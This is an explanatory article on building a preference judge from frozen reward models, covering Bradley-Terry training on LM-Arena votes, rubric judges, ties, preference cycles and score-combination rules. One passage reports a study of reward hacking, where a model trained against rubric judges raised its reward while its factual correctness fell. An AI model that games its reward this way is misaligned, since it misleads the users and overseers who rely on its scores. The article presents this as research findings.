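# Combining frozen reward models into one preference judge for tasks without a checkable answer

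## Non-verifiable tasks and the reward models that judge them

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number meant to track human preference. Developers use these numbers to choose among several drafts of a response and, in reinforcement learning, to adjust a language model so that its later responses score higher. They need reward models most for non-verifiable tasks, which have no answer key, proof or executable test to check responses against. Many reward models now exist, each with its own training data and weaknesses, and researchers have begun to combine several into one judge without changing them.

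### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

Suppose a user asks for a short eulogy for her grandfather, a clock repairer, and supplies a few facts about his life and his house. One response takes the facts in order, from his apprenticeship to the shop he kept for forty years, and closes by thanking the mourners. Another begins and ends in his hallway, where eleven clocks each showed a slightly different time. A program could confirm that both eulogies keep to the facts, have no grammatical mistakes, and are the same length, but no program could settle which is better, because his widow may prefer the first and a grandson the second without either being wrong.

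Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, collected 1,800 English and Chinese pairs of this kind across 51 categories of writing, including eulogies. An automated screen first removed about 15 per cent of the raw responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt. Annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable writing and 3 means work fit to publish. The team kept a pair only when at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, so a pair can count as having a right answer even if the third annotator disagreed.

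A program can check the answer to a maths problem. If the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the program compares the last line of the response with 5,050. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the program runs the function on lists whose sorted order is known. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines verifiable tasks as those where a response can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and treats aesthetics and creativity as non-verifiable. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) classes some checkable answers as hard to verify, such as formulas that look different but are equal. Still, a correct checker returns the same verdict whoever runs it, while a reward derived from human preferences reflects the annotators' disagreement, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out formally.

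Many requests have both checkable and uncheckable parts. An essay on the causes of the First World War contains dates and citations that a reader can look up, and an argument that nobody can mark right or wrong. For such cases, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference response, and gives zero reward to any response with fabricated citations. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required human annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code executed before choosing the better response. These checks can disqualify an essay, but they cannot rank two essays that pass.

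### From hidden states to a single number

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. The prompt and the response enter as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector for every token, typically several thousand numbers long in the larger models. This vector is the hidden state. In a model that writes text, a final component turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers put a different component there, called a head, which returns one number. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, for example, attached a single linear layer to the last hidden state. With $h(x,y)$ for the hidden state that the rest of the network, the backbone, computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$, such a head has the form

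$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ a constant. Training uses pairs of responses with a human preference between them, and a loss function (usually the Bradley-Terry loss) pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other. Nothing in this procedure gives the number a unit. A score of 4.2 means little until one compares it with the same model's score for another response to the same prompt.

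Freezing a reward model means leaving all its weights unchanged while training something else on its outputs. Each frozen reward model in a combined judge is called an expert, though it may not be reliable. One reason to freeze a reward model is to reuse the work that went into training it. For example, Liu and colleagues trained their models on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected from a pool of 40 million, and others can use those models without repeating that work.

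Freezing the reward models also reduces the compute needed for training. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a judge called Constrained Shared-Private Fusion on three frozen reward models of about 8 billion parameters each. They ran the reward models over the data in advance, stored the scores and hidden states, and trained only a fusion module of 17.45 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the frozen total. Adding a newly released reward model requires retraining only this module. However, all three reward models still have to run to judge a new response, and training the module cannot recover information about a response that is missing from their hidden states.

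### Pairwise accuracy, and what it leaves out

Because scores only mean something in comparison, researchers test reward models on pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the preferred response in pair $i$, $y_i^-$ is the other, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50 per cent on average.

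The meaning of the figure depends on where the preferences come from. Fein and colleagues took theirs from Reddit upvotes, so a high score is evidence that a judge can predict what Reddit readers like. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to medical answers, where the preferred response was one that practitioners had approved and the other was a copy that the researchers had deliberately altered. A high score on those pairs is evidence that a judge can detect errors.

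Human votes can differ from correctness because a voter may pick the more fluent of two confident answers to a technical question without checking either. The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark has separate parts for human votes and correctness, and Liu and colleagues report results in which two models rank in opposite orders on the two parts. OffsetBias, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 59.2 per cent on votes and 64.1 on correctness, while an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 63.6 and 61.9. The choice of measure can therefore decide which of two middling models looks better. Still, the two abilities tend to go together, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3 beat both models on both parts, with 70.6 and 75.1.

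Disagreement among people also limits how often a judge can agree with their votes. If 70 of 100 voters would choose the eulogy with the clocks, a judge that always picks it agrees with 70 per cent of the votes, and no judge can do better on that pair. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that seven reward models scored from 59.0 to 84.1 per cent on RewardBench 2, a benchmark oriented towards correctness, but only from 60.0 to 68.7 per cent on everyday subjective requests. The paper proposes that the second range is narrow because people split about 70 to 30 on subjective tasks. This is a guess based on the models' scores, and the models could also have stalled at the same level because they share a weakness. Repeated votes by different people on the same pair would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

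### Three families of evaluator

Zhang and colleagues sort the evaluators for non-verifiable tasks into reward models trained on preferences, language-model judges that follow a written rubric, and methods that use several evaluators together.

The best evidence for preference training comes from fiction. Fein and colleagues paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and kept pairs in which the winner had clearly more upvotes despite having been online for less time. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 newer ones. Their best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner in 78 per cent of the test pairs. They also tested general-purpose language models as judges without training them for the task. The strongest of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 per cent, and small open models scored between 56 and 60 per cent.

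The weakness of such a model is that it learns anything that correlates with votes. In the raw Reddit pairs, the winning story was the longer one 65 per cent of the time, and a model that Fein's team trained without correcting for this strongly favoured length and levelled off at 70 per cent accuracy. Ying and colleagues tested four widely used scalar reward models on their screened writing pairs and found a mean accuracy of 52.7 per cent, barely above chance. (Their English results for two unrelated models are identical to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one of the two out changes the mean by less than a point.) The two findings are compatible because Fein's models were trained on readers' votes on stories, whereas Ying's team tested off-the-shelf models. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict did far better on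 the English pairs, at 81.8 per cent. But two others in the same series reached only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent, and in Fein's experiments written reasoning lowered accuracy to 72 per cent, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the high score.

A rubric judge makes the criteria explicit. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model first writes 7 to 20 criteria for the prompt at hand, each with a weight, and a second model then marks each criterion as met or not. With $c_j$ equal to 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

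$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A rubric for the eulogy might have three criteria, which check whether it names his trade (essential, weight 1.0), contains a particular memory (important, 0.7) and thanks the mourners (optional, 0.3). The eulogy with the clocks meets the first two and scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. The plain one meets the first and the last and scores 0.65. If the author of the rubric swaps the labels "important" and "optional", the plain eulogy wins by the same margin. The result therefore depends on a contested choice of criteria and weights, but people can at least read that choice and argue about it. An answer key can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion.

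Rubrics have produced large gains as a training signal. Gunjal and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on rubric rewards with one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and the same language model judged both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect a shared format. On a multiple-choice science test, which has an answer key, the relative gain was 7 per cent.

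A rubric can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on how it is written. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses with and without rubrics. It agreed with PPE's human votes 67.1 per cent of the time without a rubric and 55.2 per cent with one generated from the prompt alone. Agreement rose to 73.7 per cent after the team refined the rubrics by splitting criteria that too many sample responses met, dropping those that favoured a weaker model's responses, and reducing the weight of criteria that overlapped. On JudgeBench, whose pairs come from knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tasks, the corresponding figures were 55.6, 42.9 and 73.3 per cent. Creative prose may be harder to judge, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that both off-the-shelf judges and generated rubrics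 undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model prose.

Training against a rubric can also produce a model that judges prefer only when they have the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical prompts with a strong judge, then had three leading language models compare it with the untrained version. These judges chose the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The researchers point to the rubrics, in which 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. No human votes decided which verdict was right, and the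 team ran each configuration only once. Still, factual correctness, the checkable part of a mixed task, fell while the reward rose.

Combining evaluators may help if their faults differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which a panel of smaller language-model judges outperformed a single large one and showed less bias towards any one model family. It then uses a panel of rubric judges, including the spread between their ratings, as a reward during training. Zhang and colleagues report a similar advantage for combining reward models. On votes from LM-Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses, their fused judge scored 68.04 per cent, against 60.43 for the best of its three experts used as released.

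Combining reward models can also reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the three experts' normalised scores, accuracy was 56.49 per cent, lower than the best expert alone, because the two weaker models counted as much as the strong one. Averaging also cannot remove an error that several experts make on the same response. Part of the fused judge's headline gain comes from training on LM-Arena votes. A small module trained on the same votes with only the best expert's signals reached 66.84 per cent, so the other two experts account for about 1.2 points of the gain.

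### Two places to join reward models

The simplest way to combine frozen experts is to combine the scores that their heads output. Each expert $k$ gives the response one score $s_k$, and the judge computes $r = f(s_1, \dots, s_K)$, where $f$ may be an average or a rule that picks one expert for each prompt. This needs little or no training, and it works even when the owner of a reward model releases only its scores.

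The other place to combine the models is before the heads, where the judge computes $r = g(h_1, \dots, h_K)$ from the hidden states. A head turns thousands of numbers into one, so many different hidden states produce the same score. An expert might give both eulogies 2.1, the plain one for its order and the other for its imagery. A judge that receives only the scores cannot tell them apart, though their hidden states may differ. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su, et al., 2025) reports a similar result for language-model judges. Their written ratings bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, but small classifiers trained on their internal activations recovered usable differences in quality even where the output probabilities were badly calibrated. But the hidden states of two models can differ in length, and a given position in one vector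 has no fixed counterpart in the other, so $g$ has to include a learned translation into a common space, and learning it takes human votes.

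## Learning from pairwise human votes

When a voter on LM-Arena picks one of two responses, the site records which one won, but not how good either was. To train a judge on such votes, developers need a rule that links each choice to the judge's scores for the two responses. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons.

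### From a vote to a loss

The model gives each response a positive strength and assumes that its chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths combined. A response with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the probability that a voter prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

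The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is called the margin. Training then looks for rewards that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. If the votes are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per vote. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and averaging gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_i}\right), \qquad \Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-).$$

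Suppose a judge scores the eulogy with the clocks 1.9 and the plain one 1.1. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a voter prefers the one with the clocks is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, if the voter does prefer it, and $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, if the voter picks the plain one.

The correction after each vote equals the probability the judge had given to the outcome that did not happen. In the example, it is 0.31 after the expected vote and 0.69 after the surprising one. At a margin of 3, it is 0.95 after a contrary vote. Votes that contradict a confident score therefore produce the largest corrections, even if the voter clicked the wrong button.

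If 70 of 100 voters prefer the clocks, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, where the predicted probability is 0.70. A larger margin would lower the loss on the 70 votes but raise it by more on the other 30. In practice a pair usually has only one vote, so the judge has to estimate such proportions from many similar pairs.

### Scores without a zero point

Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels:

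$$\big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Scores of 101.9 and 101.1 fit the votes on the eulogies as well as 1.9 and 1.1. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so scores for different prompts are not comparable. The votes do constrain the size of the margins. Doubling every reward would raise the predicted probability in the example from 0.69 to 0.83, but it would not change the order of the responses or the pairwise accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

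Public leaderboards have the same problem when they fit Bradley-Terry scores to whole models, and they solve it by convention. LMArena (2025) fixes one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points and measures the others against it. On the common scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, a margin of 0.8 corresponds to about 139 points.

A judge trained only on which response won cannot tell whether either was acceptable. LM-Arena, first called Chatbot Arena, has a separate button for voters who think both responses are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1 per cent over the period. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast,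 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This supports training on comparisons, since a label of "acceptable" from 2023 would not mean the same thing a year later.

### Ties and mistaken votes

The two probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model add up to 1, so the model assigns no probability to a tie. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of votes in three arena datasets.

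Developers can drop ties or count each one as half a win and half a loss. The second method gives the lowest loss when the two scores are equal, so it treats a tie as evidence that the two sides are equal. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on ratings of whole models. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a relative 1 to 3 per cent. Ties were about a third more likely on very easy or highly objective questions, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. But a reward model scores responses, and two models of unequal ability can both correctly name the capital of France. A tie may therefore still be good evidence that two responses are equally good, even if it reveals little about the models' relative ability.

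A third option is to add ties to the model as an outcome of their own. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, did so in a study of where readers prefer an advertisement to appear in a response. They used an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson. Without their extra term for presentation order, and with strengths $v = e^{r}$, it gives

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_1 v_2}}{v_1 + v_2 + \nu\sqrt{v_1 v_2}},$$

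where $\nu$ measures how readily voters declare ties. With $\nu = 1$ and a margin of 0.8, the probabilities are 0.47 for a win, 0.32 for a tie and 0.21 for a loss. Among the decisive votes the better response still wins 69 per cent, as before. The loss that Zhang and colleagues used for CSPF has no such term, and each of its training pairs has one preferred response.

Some decisive votes are mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that when there are only two possible labels, noise simply flips one to the other. Suppose 90 per cent of voters truly prefer one response, but one vote in ten flips at random. The observed share falls to 82 per cent, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Random flips shrink the margins but cannot reverse the order unless more than half of the votes flip.

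Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to predict ratings from 14 personas played by a language model, then replaced some of the raters with faulty ones. When 30 per cent of the raters gave random noise, the predictions still explained more than half of the variance in the ratings. When 50 per cent were consistently too harsh, too generous or avoided the ends of the scale, the figure fell below 40 per cent. The comparison is rough because the shares of faulty raters differ. Pairwise votes avoid part of this problem, because a rater who scores every response two points too high still prefers the same one. They do not help when raters favour one kind of response, such as the longer one.

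### Cycles and divided voters

A single reward per response also implies that preferences are consistent. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Yet a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each member is consistent. Three voters who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB produce this cycle, with a majority of two to one in each comparison. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent the preferences of such a group, whatever loss it is trained with.

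*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three models form a cycle, each beating the next 80 per cent of the time. Because the cycle is symmetric, the Bradley-Terry model fits equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. A strict ranking can get at most two of the three majorities right and agree with at most 60 per cent of the votes, while a judge free to treat each pair separately could agree with 80 per cent.

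The general preference model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes both responses at once and returns a comparison score that need not come from two separate rewards. This flexibility requires more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a case in which an unrestricted estimator learns each pair separately, while a reward model pools all comparisons that involve a given response. For the same number of votes, the bound on the unrestricted estimator's error is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of responses. A policy trained against that estimator would then have larger errors to exploit. The result compares upper bounds, so actual errors could differ by less.

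It is hard to tell whether preferences among responses form cycles on LM-Arena, because detecting a cycle requires people to compare three responses to the same prompt. Voters write their own prompts, and almost no prompt recurs with a different pair of models, according to *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's page documenting the site's 2025 data.

Disagreement between groups is probably more common. Suppose 60 per cent of readers always want a eulogy to be plain and 40 per cent always want imagery. The Bradley-Terry loss fits a margin of 0.41 in favour of the plain version, so the judge always ranks that version higher, which is wrong for the 40 per cent. The votes would look the same if every reader had a mild preference and chose the plain version six times out of ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that pairwise votes alone cannot identify the types of voter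 behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

A reward model can serve different groups when the prompt reveals who is asking. Khalaf and colleagues split LM-Arena votes by the language of the prompt and looked for the mix of models that no rival would beat on average. On the pooled votes, that mix was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead optimized for the language group that the mix served worst, it included four models. Because a reward model reads the prompt, it can learn different preferences for Spanish and English prompts, but it cannot distinguish between two people with different preferences who send the same prompt.

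### Who votes on LM-Arena, and on what

Zhang and colleagues trained CSPF on what they call a cleaned preference dataset derived from votes on LM-Arena, a free public website. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading scale.

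By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Of the conversations, 77 per cent were in English. An automated analysis sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, none with more than about 1 per cent of the prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They also warned that prompts from a chat website may not resemble those in professional use.

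A later public release, covering April to July 2025, contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Slightly more than half of the recent prompts were in English. LMArena's prompt tags include maths, code and creative writing, so some of the votes come from tasks with checkable answers.

The votes are not independent either. About 70 per cent of the votes in the release were the first in their session, but the longest session had 118, so a few persistent visitors can have much more influence than the typical voter. Earlier choices also affect later ones, because after each decisive vote the site gives the winning response to two new models as context for the next round.

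### Style and length

Voters respond to presentation, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. The most detailed recent evidence comes from compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from the site using a Bradley-Terry model with one score for each AI model and terms for differences in formatting, length and language between the two responses.

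When the model included only formatting, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11 per cent once length and language were included, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 52.6 per cent. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8 per cent higher odds. Length was associated with 8.3 per cent higher odds when the researchers included it alongside formatting, but longer responses also tend to have more lists and bold text, so the separate estimates are uncertain.

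These associations may reflect real differences in quality, since a longer response may be more complete and headings may make it easier to use. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. *Judging the Judges* reports a small human study of 30 pairs, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (markup for bold text and lists). Annotators agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs, less than a consistent preference for markdown would have produced.

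Other influences on votes don't show up in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which documents the French site, mentions that users may find faster responses more reliable, and that some may not read both responses before voting. A judge that receives only the prompt and the response cannot learn about speed, so such votes act as noise. But bold text is visible in the response, so a judge trained on the raw votes will learn users' preference for it.

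### How often people agree

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had two experts, both Berkeley graduate students, fact-check the answers and cast their own votes in battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The experts agreed with the site's users on 73 to 83 per cent of battles and with each other on 79 to 90 per cent.

These figures look higher than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Against Llama-2-13B it won 81.2 per cent of the time with users and 89.4 per cent with one of the experts. Two people who voted at these rates without reading anything would agree about 75 per cent of the time, and the actual agreement was 72.8. In the other three comparisons of users with experts, agreement was 5 to 12 points above the equivalent baseline. (This calculation treats every vote as a win or a loss, and ties would change it somewhat.)

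The other common figure for agreement among human judges is over 80 per cent, reported in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. It comes from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions that six models answered. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The models ranged widely in ability, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and pairs of today's leading models are probably harder to tell apart.

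A judge's accuracy in predicting human votes can exceed the rate at which two voters agree. If a share $q$ of voters prefers the more popular response, two random voters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a perfect judge, which always picks that response, matches a random voter with probability $q$. If voters agree 80 per cent of the time, the maximum accuracy is about 89 per cent when $q$ is the same for every pair, but only 80 per cent when voters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

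Nobody can calculate the corresponding limit for LM-Arena from its votes, because almost every pair has only one vote. CSPF's 68.04 per cent would be close to the limit if voters typically split 70 to 30 on a pair, as the paper on the user-centric leaderboard guessed, but far below it if they agree as often as voters did on MT-bench.

### What CSPF trains

In CSPF's main configuration, the three frozen experts are Skywork-Reward-V2, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, which combines several quality scores into one. The 17.45 million trainable parameters are in the layers that map the experts' hidden states into a common space, the encoders that follow, the fusion module and the final head that outputs the reward.

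At each step, the module scores both responses in 128 pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss compares each score margin with the vote, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters. Two auxiliary losses with small weights also help train the encoders. Training runs for three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and Zhang and colleagues average the main results over three runs with different random seeds.

The adapter that used only the Skywork expert came within 1.2 points of CSPF on LM-Arena after one epoch of training. CSPF trained for more epochs, which may explain some of the gap. A comparison with equal numbers of epochs would show how much.

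### Two judges with fixed rubrics

Zhang and colleagues also tested two open rubric judges. Prometheus-2-7B compares both responses and picks the better one. R3-8B scores each response separately from 1 to 5, and the response with the higher score wins. The table compares these judges with the three experts as released and with CSPF. PPE off6 is the mean accuracy over six groups of human votes from the PPE benchmark. CSPF was not trained on any of these groups.

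| Judge | Fitted to LM-Arena votes in this study | LM-Arena (%) | PPE off6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | no | 58.30 | 53.77 |
| R3-8B | no | 56.22 | 53.49 |
| OffsetBias | no | 48.62 | 55.79 |
| ArmoRM | no | 54.59 | 55.08 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | no | 60.43 | 60.24 |
| CSPF | yes | 68.04 | 61.67 |

CSPF beats Prometheus-2 by 9.7 points on LM-Arena, but the comparison is uneven because CSPF learned from LM-Arena votes and the rubric judges did not. Both rubric judges beat two of the experts as released, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, on LM-Arena, but they fall behind all three experts on PPE off6.

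Each judge also used one fixed, general rubric for every prompt, so it scored a eulogy and a sorting function on the same criteria, such as correctness, completeness and clarity. Shen and colleagues' results with GPT-4o suggest that better criteria could change the outcome considerably.

The scoring rules for R3 may have lowered its result further. Ties are likely on a five-point scale, and each one earned half credit. If R3 had tied on 30 per cent of pairs, for example, its score of 56.22 per cent would mean it got about 59 per cent of the other pairs right. Zhang and colleagues also ran R3 without its extended reasoning mode.

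A fairer test would train a rubric judge on the same votes, or at least fit its criteria weights to them. Ai and colleagues' study of advertisements suggests that such training can matter more than general ability. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the study's human votes predicted held-out votes better than eight leading models without that training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

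## Combining the final scores of several reward models

A judge that uses only its experts' final scores needs a rule for combining them. Some rules need no human votes, while others use votes to learn each expert's weight. Either way, developers first have to deal with scores that have no common unit.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose one expert scores the eulogy with the clocks 12 and the plain one 8, and a second expert scores them 1 and 3. If we add the raw scores, the eulogy with the clocks wins by 13 to 11. But the first expert's scores may typically vary by 10 points between responses, and the second's by only 1. In that case, the first expert's preference for the clocks is weak, and the second's preference for the plain eulogy is strong. Adding raw scores gives more weight to the expert whose scores vary more, even if that expert is less accurate.

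The usual remedy is to standardise each expert's scores. Zhang and colleagues compute

$$\tilde{s}_k = \frac{s_k - m_k}{d_k},$$

where $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of expert $k$'s scores over the LM-Arena training responses. A small lower limit on $d_k$ prevents division by a number near zero. With standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first expert's lead for the clocks shrinks to 0.4 and the second's lead for the plain eulogy stays at 2, so the plain eulogy wins.

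Standardisation doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because a reward model's standard deviation reflects both differences between prompts and differences between responses to the same prompt. If a model scores nearly all maths responses high and nearly all poems low, its standard deviation will be large, and dividing by it will shrink the gaps between the model's scores for responses to the same prompt. The model then has less influence on the combined score, even if its comparisons are just as good as the other models'.

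Subtracting a single mean also doesn't remove the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry model allows for each prompt. The constant cancels when a judge averages scores and compares two responses to the same prompt, but it can change the outcome under other rules for combining scores.

### Averages and worst cases

The mean of the standardised scores is

$$r_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde{s}_k(x,y).$$

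A high score from one expert can make up for a low score from another. Suppose three experts give response A the scores 2, 2 and −2, and give response B 0.5 each. The mean prefers A, by 0.67 to 0.50, but more cautious rules prefer B:

| Rule | Response A (2, 2, −2) | Response B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| Median | 2.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.22 | 0.50 | B |
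| Worst case (minimum) | −2.00 | 0.50 | B |
| LSC with reference 0 | −2.38 | −1.42 | B |

Which rule is better depends on why the third expert gave A such a low score. B should win if the third expert was the only one that penalized an invented fact in the eulogy, but A should win if that expert scores irony badly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried the first four rules on groups of five reward models. They wanted a combined score that falls when the models disagree, so that a language model in training would get less reward from one reward model's mistake. The minimum did worse overall than the other three rules. The models in each group differed only in their random seeds and were about equally accurate. With experts of unequal accuracy, the minimum would probably do even worse, because the weakest expert could give any response a low combined score.

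The minimum also depends on the arbitrary constant. If we add 3 to both of the third expert's scores, A's scores become 2, 2 and 1, and B's become 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The third expert's margin doesn't change, and A's mean is still 0.17 higher than B's. But the minimum is now 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so ranking by it puts A first instead of B.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this can make both the minimum and the median meaningless. They solved the problem during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Developers who combine frozen reward models can't do this, but they can compare each score with the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

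### The log-sigmoid-centred sum

The log-sigmoid-centred sum, or LSC, works this way. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived it for reinforcement learning, where developers maximise a reward $u$ but penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour $\pi_0$. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model produces responses with probability

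$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

Wang and colleagues wanted to make good responses more likely, in proportion to $P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$. This happens if $u$ is the logarithm of $P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. They define a good response as one that a person would prefer to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$.

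With several reward models, the aim is a response that is good on every property, such as both helpful and harmless. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

$$r_{\text{LSC}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(s_k(x,y) - s_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

For example, Wang and colleagues compare two responses. The first has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and the second has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. The sum of the Bradley-Terry rewards is the same for both responses. But the chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81 per cent for the first response and 45 per cent for the second, so LSC scores the first higher.

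Under this rule, a change in a low score affects the sum more than the same change in a high score. With a reference of 0, raising an expert's score from −2 to −1 adds 0.81 to the sum, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.08. This is why response A loses in the table. With a single expert, the transformation would not change the ranking of responses to a prompt, because $\log\sigma$ always rises with the score.

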